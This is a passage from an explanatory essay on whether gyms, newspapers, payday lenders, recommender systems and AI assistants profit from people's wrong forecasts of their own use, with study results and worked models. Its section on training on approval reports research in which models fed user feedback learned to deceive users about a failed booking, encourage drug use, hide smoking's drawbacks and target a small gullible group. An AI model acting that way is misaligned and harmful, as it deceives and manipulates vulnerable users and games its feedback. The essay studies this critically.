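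Any seller of a monthly service that customers want might choose automatic renewal because it is convenient. All ten services renewed automatically, including the one that gained only 14% from inattention.

### Readers who saw it coming

To find out whether people foresee their inertia, researchers have to observe them before they subscribe. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) did this with 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. Each reader saw an offer for a two-week or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. The researchers randomly assigned whether the trial would become a paid subscription unless the reader canceled, or end unless the reader renewed. After the trial, every subscriber paid €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that.

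Automatic renewal cut the number of people who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35%, even though a reader who expects to cancel on time should not mind it. Counting the next 20 months as well, 23% fewer people ever subscribed. An earlier draft by Miller and colleagues (2023) reported smaller effects, with subscriptions down 24% and subscribers down 10%, so the exact sizes depend on how the researchers handle the data.

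These readers had good reason to be wary. Miller and colleagues estimate that about half of readers are inert, and that an inert subscriber who wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, an inert reader who wants only a free four-week trial would pay an average of about €175 for months she does not want, though if she is naive she expects to pay nothing.

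For several months after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than readers offered a trial that canceled itself, and many of those who accepted were paying for a subscription they didn't use. In one comparison, 49% of the subscribers whose trial had renewed automatically visited the site in the two weeks after the trial ended, compared with 91% of those who had actively renewed. After about a year, the group offered the self-canceling trial had more subscribers.

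Miller and colleagues estimate that only 8% of inert readers are naive, or about 4% of all readers. Other ways of choosing the sample raise the 8% figure to as much as 17%. The low estimate depends partly on how they define naivety. In their main model, a reader either knows her exact chance of failing to cancel or thinks it is zero. A reader who expects a 50% chance when it is really 85% fits neither type. An alternative model in their appendix allows people to underestimate the cost of canceling without ignoring it, and puts the share of such people at 77%. The confidence interval for that share runs from 13% to 80%, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell us much about partial naivety. The data do show convincingly that many people foresee enough of their inertia to avoid the offer.

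This changes how one should read the gym and card studies, which include only people who had already signed up and leave out those who saw the danger and stayed away. At the newspaper, naive readers were up to five times as common among people who took the renewing trial as among readers in general. A subscriber who knew the risk and accepted it has not been exploited in the sense used here, even if she later pays for months she does not use. Part of the 87% that inattention adds to revenue in the card study may come from such people.

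Automatic renewal brought the newspaper more money at first. Its advantage settled at about 2.5 cents per reader who saw an offer, compared with average revenue of 29 cents per reader, and was no longer statistically significant by the 16th month. These figures exclude advertising revenue, which a newspaper with fewer subscribers may lose. Miller and colleagues also looked for a way to offer automatic renewal only to naive readers. They could predict from browsing history how much a reader would value the newspaper, but predicted naivety did little to improve the choice of offer.

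The experiment cannot show that the publisher set out to exploit anyone, because it assigned terms to readers at random. If anything, the newspaper's usual trial for new readers suggests the publisher did not, since that trial was free, ended by itself and did not require a credit card. But regular subscriptions renewed automatically, and readers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

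### What payday borrowers expect

A payday loan is a small loan that is due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States, it typically costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391% a year. Most borrowers soon take out another, and critics argue that these borrowers did not expect to.

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked 1,205 people who had just borrowed from a large lender in Indiana how likely they were to take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks. The average answer was 70%. State records showed that 74% of the control group did so. Before releasing the result, the researchers told 103 experts that the true rate was about 70% and asked them what borrowers would predict. The experts' average guess was 40%.

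Inexperienced borrowers underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. These borrowers, about a quarter of the sample, had taken no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months. The others were right on average, although individual errors in opposite directions may have canceled out. Borrowers may learn from experience, or the people who keep borrowing may have been more realistic from the start. The difference remained when Allcott and colleagues adjusted for income, credit score and loan size, but these adjustments don't rule out the second explanation.

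Borrowers also seemed to know that they had a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues offered them $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks, and asked how much guaranteed money they would take instead. Borrowers expected the reward to cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%, which made their expected payment $50. But they would sometimes have to forgo a loan they wanted, so the reward would be worth only about $40 to someone with no self-control problem and no dislike of risk. Borrowers valued it at $52 on average, which suggests that they wanted an extra incentive not to borrow. From these answers, the researchers estimate an average β of 0.74 to 0.83 and an average β̂ of 0.76 to 0.87, so the typical borrower is only slightly naive.

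The reward cut borrowing by about 4 percentage points, not the 20 borrowers expected, and experienced borrowers misjudged it too. Allcott and colleagues attribute this error to the reward's unfamiliarity and do not count it as evidence about ordinary borrowing. That seems fair for their purpose, but the error also suggests that what people learn about one set of terms may not help them when a lender introduces another.

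Other research on payday loans is mixed. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Ronald Mann in which 60% of borrowers predicted to within three days when they would get out of debt. They also describe an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse in which first-time borrowers borrowed less after learning about fees and how often people borrow again, as one would expect if new borrowers are too optimistic. Later studies of gyms, by contrast, have again found substantial naivety. Payday borrowers may predict better because they get clear feedback every few weeks and have more money at stake.

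So misprediction looks large among new payday borrowers and small among the rest. The study does not measure how much lenders earn from it, but most of the fees on repeat loans must come from people who expected to borrow again. Slight naivety could still be expensive under a contract like the one Heidhues and Kőszegi describe, where a tiny forecasting error leads to a large penalty. Allcott and colleagues argue that this result disappears when unexpected expenses make repayment harder in some weeks, because a small error then changes only a few decisions. In their model, people with the estimated β and β̂ get 89% to 96% as much benefit from payday loans as a time-consistent borrower would.

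We can infer little about the lender's purpose from the terms of its loans. Indiana caps payday fees, and the lender charges the maximum, as its main competitors do. An accounting firm put the industry's pre-tax profit margin below 9%, but customers can lose a lot even when firms' profits are low, as the models of competition showed.

### Fees that buyers could avoid

These studies provide less evidence about hidden add-ons, because the main charges were openly disclosed. The newspaper explained its renewal terms before readers signed up, and the payday lender displayed its fees in its stores and online. For that reason, Allcott and colleagues chose not to study hidden fees. The less obvious cost of a payday loan comes when a borrower's check bounces. Her bank then typically charges about $30 and the lender another $25. The researchers did not examine whether borrowers foresee these fees.

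The gyms also had a less visible charge. Members who canceled after the tenth of the month owed the next month's fee. In *Overestimating Self-Control*, an earlier draft of the gym study, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) surveyed people in the mall about similar deadlines at their own clubs. Of the 20 members whose clubs had a deadline, only one knew the date. Customers can therefore be unaware of an avoidable charge, but the survey doesn't measure how often they paid it or how much the clubs earned from it. A club might also set a deadline just to simplify its billing.

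Rebates are a closer comparison. A buyer who must claim her discount after the purchase pays extra if she never does, so she can misjudge a rebate much as she can misjudge an add-on. According to Miller and colleagues' summary of a field experiment that Matthias Rodemeier published in 2025, shoppers knew that they might not claim a rebate, so the offer attracted less interest. Like the newspaper's readers, they allowed for their own inertia, which limits what a seller can gain from it. But they knew there was a rebate to claim, whereas the naive buyers in Gabaix and Laibson's model do not think about the fee at all, so they cannot allow for the chance that they will forget to avoid it.

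## Whether an engagement-driven recommender has the same incentive

A recommender system predicts how a person will respond to videos, posts or products, and shows her the ones that score highest. Many score items by engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, session length or return visits. Because a free video app has no membership fee to inflate, it is more like the private bar than the gym. The bar earns more when a customer stays for drinks she did not plan to have.

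The argument that such a system gains from naivety has four premises:

1. The system's reward rises with use.
2. People use it more than they planned to, and fail to foresee this.
3. The system can find what produces the excess use.
4. The user's loss does not return to the system as her departure.

If all four hold, the system will tend to exploit its users' wrong forecasts even if nobody at the company intends it.

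### What the system earns from use

The first premise is the easiest to confirm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, who typically spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. The platform earns money from advertisements, virtual gifts that viewers send to live-streamers, and products sold through videos. All three depend on how long people stay, so total engagement is its central business metric. Its recommender scores each video by predicting responses such as viewing time, likes and shares, and weighting them according to the company's business goals.

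Other platforms use a more refined reward than minutes spent. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe the system at Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images. It rewards items that lead to further saves and downloads later in the session, and penalizes items that people close almost as soon as they open them. The engineers chose these signals because they predict whether someone will keep coming back. The reward still rises with use, both in the next few seconds and over the following weeks.

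The premise is weaker for a service that charges a flat subscription and carries no advertising. Such a service earns nothing from an extra hour of viewing unless that hour makes the customer less likely to cancel.

### One more item

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform can fail its users even if its only aim is to please them. The platform can measure how long users stay but not how much they value the time, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

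In their model, a person has a planning self and an impulsive self, and views a stream of items one at a time. While she is still interested, each item is worth v on average to her planning self. After each item, her interest continues with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. To view each item, she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead.

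An item appeals to her impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, the quality that makes people keep eating potato chips.

Her session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until she has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second she keeps scrolling anyway, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Her expected session length T and utility S are

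E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues measure utility by the preferences of the planning self, much as the long-run standard does. They also assume that this self is sophisticated. She knows the value of a visit, including any impulsive scrolling, and stays away if that value is negative.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five items per visit on average and gains 1 from each.

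| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, her sessions get longer until she suddenly stops visiting. Engagement peaks at p = 5/6, where she views ten items and gets a utility of exactly 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only p, engagement is highest when the user is indifferent between visiting and staying away.

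At that point she has lost the 5 she would have gained from a feed that didn't tempt her impulsive self. But she forecast every visit correctly and is no worse off than without the app, so this is not exploitation in the sense used here. The sophisticated member of a gym without rivals likewise had a net gain of 0.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. Suppose that more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p. As p rises, utility first climbs to a peak of 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and she views about six items. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where she views 14.5 items and utility is back to 0. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell when it has passed the point where her utility is highest.

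Engagement can be a misleading guide to what users value even when nobody scrolls impulsively. Someone may spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on a single short one that answers her question, because the series takes longer to give her what she came for. Engagement is a good guide when no content strongly tempts people to keep consuming it and all of it is about equally valuable.

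### A visitor who underestimates the pull

Kleinberg and colleagues do not consider a naive planning self, but their formulas extend to her if she decides whether to visit using a forecast p̂ instead of the true p. The contract models replace β with β̂ in the same way.

Suppose p = 0.9 but she forecasts 0.5. She expects to view 6 items and gain 4, but she views 14 and loses 4. A sophisticated user would have left for good, but she expects to gain 4 from the next visit as well, so she returns.

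If her forecast stays at 0.5 whatever the platform does, engagement no longer has a peak. At p = 0.95 she views 24 items and loses 14. She also never leaves suddenly, so the platform loses its only warning of the problem. This matters even if the platform's owners only want their users to be happy.

A slightly naive user loses much less than a very naive one. With these numbers, she stays away if she expects more than ten items per visit. If she underestimates the length of her visits by 4%, the platform can push her to about 10.4 items, leaving her 0.4 worse off than if she had never opened the app. If she underestimates by 40%, it can push her to 16.7 items and a loss of 6.7. In the credit model of Heidhues and Kőszegi, by contrast, the lender can set a penalty that makes even a tiny misjudgment expensive. The feed in this model has no such penalty, so the harm grows with the size of the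 error.

The very naive user should learn quickly from experience. With p = 0.9, she scrolls through at least seven unwanted items on 48% of her visits, but her forecast of 0.5 leads her to expect this on fewer than 1%. She could correct herself without working out p, just by noticing how she usually feels afterwards.

But she may not keep track, because she gets no bill for an evening of videos, whereas a payday borrower pays a fee every few weeks. She can also blame a long session on a bad day. And the feed may change faster than she learns. If its pull grows a little each month, forecasts based on her past visits will consistently be too low.

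### How much people use and how much they expect to

We need data to tell whether real users resemble the slightly naive visitor or the very naive one. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured both excess use and people's forecasts of their use. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time between March and July 2020. The 1,933 people in the final sample initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

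The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while therefore made people use them less later, which means that using them is habit-forming.

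A separate random group, 60% of the sample, could set daily time limits on their own apps, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, though someone who expected to follow her own plans would have no reason to pay for it.

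The researchers fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Without the effect of habit, the figure would be closer to the 22 minutes that the limits removed.

The forecasting error was much smaller. At three of the surveys, the researchers told people how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks, asked them to predict their future use, and offered a small reward for accuracy. People who received neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their use in the next period by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. They underestimated it each time, even though their use was steady and they had just been told their recent use.

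The first half of the second premise has strong support, but the second has much less. The measured error was 6 minutes and the estimated excess was 48, so people foresaw about seven eighths of their overuse. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the excess comes from people who know they will scroll for too long, and who are therefore more like the model's sophisticated user than its naive one.

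The 4% may understate the problem in ordinary life. Few people see an exact total of their recent use just before they decide whether to open an app. An average can also hide large errors in opposite directions. In addition, the question was about daily use over three weeks, not about the next session. Someone may know that she spends two and a half hours a day on these apps and still believe, each time she picks up her phone, that she will spend only five minutes. Her forecast for the month would then be accurate, even though she decided to open the apps each time because of a mistaken belief about how long she would spend on them.

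The experiment also found a mistake in people's choices that did not appear in their forecasts. People who knew that the payments would start in three weeks had a reason to cut down early, because a weaker habit would make the paid reductions easier. They predicted the lasting effect of the payments about correctly, but cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day before the payments began. Allcott and colleagues estimate that this was only 12% of the early reduction that someone who fully accounted for the habit would have made. They describe this as a form of projection bias in which people know about the habit but choose as if they did not. A platform can gain from this mistake even if no one makes a wrong forecast. Such gains fall outside the definition of exploitation used here, although the person may be no better protected.

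People's use of these apps also varies widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the average loss at $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year if it applied to every American social media user. But they also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in net value each year.

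On those figures, the average user is far from the point where a visit is worth nothing to her. Platforms may lack content compelling enough to bring her to that point, or they may lose users well before they reach it. The figures may also be out of date. Allcott and colleagues note that short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020 and may be among the most engaging designs. Their participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, so the results provide little evidence about teenagers.

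Evidence that people regret their use, or feel torn about it, does not settle the matter either. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of how to predict regretted sessions, cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal. A student who opens an app when she should be revising has such a conflict, but she may have correctly predicted how the next hour will go.

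### Finding what keeps people watching

A recommender can find moreish content without modeling self-control. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform never observes p, which measures moreishness. It makes a change, such as playing the next video automatically, compares session lengths with and without it, and keeps the change if sessions get longer. If they get longer because the change bypasses people's planning selves, the platform has raised p without knowing it.

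The Chinese video platform learned by accident that a campaign against late-night use can increase it. In spring 2022, it ran short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the recommender gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users, and removed the boost for each user once she had received one of the videos. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others and found that the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

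Their explanation is that the system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. It had little evidence of their interest because it rarely showed them these videos. When the reminders gave those people something to respond to, the system learned from their responses and filled more of their feeds with related content. The increase in use outlasted the boost, which fits this explanation better than a brief novelty effect.

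Luo and colleagues call the result a better match between content and users' tastes, and it may have been. But a feed with either a higher v or a higher p would lengthen sessions, and they measured use and the content of the feed, not what people thought of the extra time at 3 a.m. The experiment supports the premise that a recommender can find what increases use, but it is less clear whether the added use was excessive.

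The companies may also intend their platforms to be addictive. Allcott and colleagues report in their brief that a March 2026 decision found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. A company that looks for designs that keep users wanting more would find them faster than one that comes across them by accident.

### Looking further ahead

So far p, q and v have described the content, and the user's tastes have stayed fixed. A system that plans over many steps may also be able to increase engagement by changing her tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about this using the dynamic-reward model described earlier, in which a person's scores depend on her state of mind.

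The theorem concerns a system whose total reward is the sum of a person's approval at each step, as judged by her state of mind at that step. A recommender trained on engagement has roughly this objective, because each click reflects what she wants at the time. The theorem assumes that she has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first once the system has moved her to the second. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step after changing her than it could without changing her, and it plans far enough ahead, then every policy that maximizes its total reward will change her.

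The reason is that the system loses approval once, when it changes the user, and gains at every later step. If the change loses 100 in approval and then adds 1 per step, the system recovers the loss after 100 steps. It recovers the loss much faster with Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist. His scores are −100 before conversion and +100 after it, so the system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. If Bob does not foresee his conversion, the system gains from the same kind of error as a seller who creates a habit the buyer did not foresee.

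Making the system short-sighted is not always a remedy, as a counterexample from Carroll and colleagues shows. Clickbait attracts attention now but leaves people disillusioned with later recommendations. Suppose an honest headline brings a reward of 5 at every step, while clickbait brings 8 at first and 1 at each later step. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, but one that looks two steps ahead chooses the honest headline, which brings a total of 10 rather than 9. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

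Lengthening the horizon therefore removes bad influence that eventually lowers the system's own reward, such as clickbait, which leaves users disillusioned and less likely to click. But it may make other bad influence worthwhile for the system, such as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he ends up satisfied and the reward doesn't fall.

Pinterest's recommender is an example of one with a longer horizon. One of its rewards gives extra weight to items that a person engages with even though they are unlike her established interests. The system therefore has an incentive to broaden her interests whether or not she would have wanted it to. In a live test, this reward raised the share of weekly users who used Pinterest for two or more purposes by 0.18%. That could simply mean that someone who came for recipes discovered gardening, and she may be glad she did.

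### Whether harmed users leave

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a sophisticated user's utility never falls below 0, because she would otherwise leave. Real platforms do watch for departures. When Wang and colleagues first penalized images on Pinterest's home feed that people closed within a second, results improved overall, but lighter users became less engaged and less likely to return. They shortened the threshold to half a second for those users, and the number of returning users then rose among both lighter and heavier users.

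This works only if the people a change harms are the ones who leave. A naive user stays because she expects the next visit to be better than the last. Like the visitors to the slot-machine halls, she also has little reason to prefer a less harmful rival.

Habit weakens the protection further. A session that runs too long today makes her want to use the app more tomorrow, so it can bring her back instead of driving her away. The payment experiment fits this, since the effects of a temporary reduction lasted for weeks. A system rewarded for return visits may then rate a feed as good because it builds a habit.

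She may also end up using the app without deciding to visit it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when friends send her videos through other services, her planning self gets no chance to refuse. Notifications may similarly make a visit hard to refuse. Pinterest also applies its longer-term rewards to notifications, and in a test this raised weekly users by about 0.11%.

Wang and colleagues found that people return sooner after longer sessions. The median time to the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than 5 minutes than after shorter ones, and about 2.7 hours shorter when the cutoff was 20 minutes. One might expect the opposite if long sessions usually left people feeling they had wasted their time, and they acted on that feeling. But Wang and colleagues caution that the finding is only a correlation. People who love the site probably stay longer and come back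 sooner, and a strong habit would produce the same pattern.

Some users do get fed up and leave, and Kleinberg and colleagues observe that those who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most active. Their departure hurts the platform, but only after a long period of heavy use, and the platform may struggle to connect it to any particular change in the feed. The fourth premise therefore seems partly true. The possibility of departure limits how badly a system can treat users, but it mainly protects those who see what is happening to them.

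### Steering the feed instead of leaving it

A user who wants to stay could try to teach the algorithm what she wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she would have to plan for teaching it to be worthwhile.

His model has tempting items, which hold her for longer, and rewarding items, which are better for her. Her planning self decides whether to start an item, but her impulsive self decides how long she stays with it. If she always starts the tempting items, the algorithm will keep showing them because they produce more engagement. To get rewarding items, she must refuse some tempting ones that she would have enjoyed.

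She may have it easy if many other users want the same as she does, since the algorithm may already favor the rewarding items. When most others prefer the tempting kind, she has to distinguish herself. If r_a is what she gets from a tempting item and r_b what she gets from a rewarding one, refusing is worthwhile only if her planning horizon is longer than

r_b/(r_b − r_a)

With r_b = 10 and r_a = 8, a user needs to look more than 5 steps ahead to refuse the tempting item. With r_a = 9, she needs to look more than 10 steps ahead. The horizon is longest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the other, because refusing it then means giving up a lot now for a small gain at each later step. A user who does not look that far ahead gives in and gets the feed that suits the algorithm's objective.

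A small costly signal helps. Suppose she can press a button to say that she is not interested, at a cost c to her. She can then reveal what she wants without refusing tempting items altogether, although she must still start them less often. If α is the length of a rewarding session divided by the length of a tempting one, the horizon she needs falls to

(r_b − αr_a + c)/(r_b − r_a)

With a penalty of 0.5 for pressing the button, the horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.25 if tempting items hold her twice as long, but only to 4.85 if they hold her ten times as long. The button helps least when the content is most tempting, because the algorithm has so much to gain from each session that she must refuse nearly all of it anyway.

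Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. His users may be impatient, but they discount exponentially, so they do not postpone a plan they have made. Present bias makes the burden heavier. Suppose a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 gets 8 from the tempting item in front of her and 10 from every rewarding item once she has refused one tempting item. If she refuses now, she loses 8. If she waits one step, she loses the 10 she would have received at the next step, which she counts as 5. So she decides to refuse the next one, and if she is naive she will keep postponing, like the subscriber who always means to cancel next month.

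With the button, she gives up less when she acts, so a milder bias no longer stops her. In this example, the β above which she would act at once falls from 0.8 to about 0.69, so at β = 1/2 she still puts it off.

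## Whether an AI assistant has the same incentive

The first of the four premises about recommenders, that the system's reward rises with use, is less certain for an AI assistant such as ChatGPT than for a video app. Every answer uses computing power, so an extra question from a customer who has already paid is an expense for the company. Whether the premise holds depends on how the company charges its customers and how it trains the model, and one of these can favor more use while the other favors less.

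### What each way of charging rewards

Suppose an answer costs the company 0.04 to produce and is worth 0.10 to a customer when she has a use for it. The company sells unlimited answers for 20 a month. She expects to ask for 250, which would be worth 25 to her, so she subscribes. In fact she asks for 100, worth 10, and ends up 10 worse off than if she had not subscribed.

Now suppose the assistant is free and advertisers pay the company 0.06 per answer, 0.02 more than the answer costs to produce. She plans to ask for 100 answers a month. But each answer ends with a tempting suggestion for another question, and she asks for 350. By the long-run standard, each of the 250 extra answers leaves her 0.05 worse off, because she would rather have spent the time on something else. Her total loss from them is 12.5, which is more than the 10 she gains from the useful answers.

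| | Flat fee of 20 | Free with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she expects to use | 250 | 100 |
| Answers she uses | 100 | 350 |
| Gain she expects | +5 | +10 |
| Actual gain (long-run standard) | −10 | −2.5 |
| Company's profit if her forecast were right | 10 | 2 |
| Company's actual profit | 16 | 7 |

The first company profits from underuse, like the gym, and the second from overuse, like the private bar.

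Renewals complicate the first case. Suppose a light user has a 50% chance of canceling at the end of each month and a heavy user has a 20% chance. The light user pays for two months on average and brings in 2 × 16 = 32, while the heavy user pays for five months and brings in 5 × 10 = 50. The company would now like her to use the assistant more. But if light users tend to forget about the subscription and so also have only a 20% chance of canceling, each brings in 5 × 16 = 80. The most profitable customer is then one who hardly uses the assistant and forgets to cancel. The evidence on card replacements and newspaper trials suggests that such customers can be common.

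A company can also charge per answer, as the bar charges per drink. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets both reward continued interaction, even when less would be better for the user.

According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. These aims suit a flat subscription, because long sessions cost the company money and renewals bring in revenue. But return visits are also a kind of engagement, and as with a video feed, they can come from habit as well as usefulness.

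Advertising would give OpenAI a stronger reason to want long sessions. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in December 2025 that the company would delay its advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. A company with both subscribers and a free version with advertisements could gain when subscribers underuse the product and free users overuse it, even if both groups use the same model.

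### What training on approval can teach a model

The company's revenue plan affects the model only if it influences how developers train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. These people are usually paid raters, but a company can also use its customers' feedback. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, which proved very popular. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this feedback did not improve much on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning.

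In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where such training could lead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave Llama's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

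Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to win approval. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs. It claimed that a ticket booking had gone through when the booking had failed out of the user's sight. When a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. In this simulation, users who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it and then gave the model better ratings.

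Only some of these cases resemble profiting from people's wrong predictions about their own preferences. In the false booking case, the model deceives the user about the world. In the drug case, it gives in to the user's current temptation, whether or not she saw that temptation coming. The smoking case comes closest, because the model gets a higher reward for leading the user into something that could become an unforeseen habit.

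In the conversations about drugs and similar temptations, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others sensible advice. It identified the 2% from details of their background, such as signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It still learned to target them when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

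An assistant can raise its approval rate by targeting even a small group of susceptible users. Suppose these users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 20% and 80%. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone honest advice yields 79.2% approval. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises that to 80.2%. Someone checking average behavior would hardly notice the change, but training can still reinforce it. Eliaz and Spiegler's seller can similarly profit from a few very naive customers without changing what it offers the rest.

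Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behavior from standard datasets did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. Adding the safe examples improved the model's scores on these tests but left much of the harmful behavior in place.

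This was an early result with small models and no real users. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior, but the simulated users' reactions were partly assumed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking setup in particular is unrealistic, but argue that it is enough for a few real people to react this way.

Later evidence from real users supports part of the account. Anderson and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made ChatGPT too flattering. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis of real conversations in which users sometimes gave higher ratings to exchanges where the assistant made judgments for them, such as by writing a sensitive personal message word for word. Neither finding shows that a commercial assistant has learned to single out susceptible people.

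Behaviors other than flattery can also increase reliance on an assistant. Cheng and colleagues analyzed the messages of 1,015 people in a three-week trial. People asked the assistant for a judgment or decision on a personal matter in 5.4% of their messages if it flattered them, 5.5% if it contradicted them, and 4.4% if it was balanced.

### How well people know their own use

The evidence so far concerns what companies and models might gain from overuse, but exploitation also requires that people fail to foresee their overuse. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message, and placed a chatbot below the answer box. The participants used it on 47% of the tasks, while people in a separate sample who only read the tasks said they would use AI for 33% of them. The gap was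 wider for the easier versions (38% versus 20%).

This comparison is imperfect evidence of naivety. The second group said how they would *prefer* to do each task, and a sophisticated person might prefer to do a sum herself while knowing that she would end up asking the chatbot. People in the first group counted as using AI if they typed a single prompt, and some did so only to check an answer or out of curiosity. The figures also come from different samples, so they cannot show how many individuals misjudged themselves.

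People also overestimated how much time AI would save them. In a second experiment, they expected it to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower. A faster model would not help much, because writing the prompt took more than half of the time. Overestimating the savings may explain why people use a chatbot for trivial tasks, but it does not explain why they used it more than the other group said they would. Expecting to save a lot of time should, if anything, make people predict that they will use AI more.

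In a third experiment, Yu and colleagues assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two more. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The AI group was also less likely to agree that working alone would have been faster. Someone who ignored this effect would underestimate her future use of AI, like the party smoker who does not foresee her later craving. But the choice came right after the first tasks, so people may have stuck with the method they had just used. The experiment does not show that a lasting habit forms, or that people fail to foresee one.

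If people do use assistants more than they expect to, a company that charges a flat fee loses from the extra use. But it could still gain if customers overestimate how much time the assistant saves them. A customer who thinks it saves her seven times as much time as it does may pay too much for a subscription, even if she knows exactly how often she will use it.

Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem of separate samples by comparing 52 people's accounts of their own use with about 140,000 messages from their chat histories. They distinguished requests for a judgment or decision on a personal matter, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", from requests for options or considerations to help the user decide for herself. People underreported the first kind. When a use of the first kind was among a person's three most common, she left it out of her account or put it near the bottom 49%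 of the time, compared with 19% for requests that left the decision to her. Only 12 people correctly named their most common use.

After seeing an analysis of their chat histories, 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said their use was about right, and 4 said they used it too little. These answers may partly reflect the analysis they had just read. The group was also small and included only people who used AI for personal matters and were willing to share their histories.

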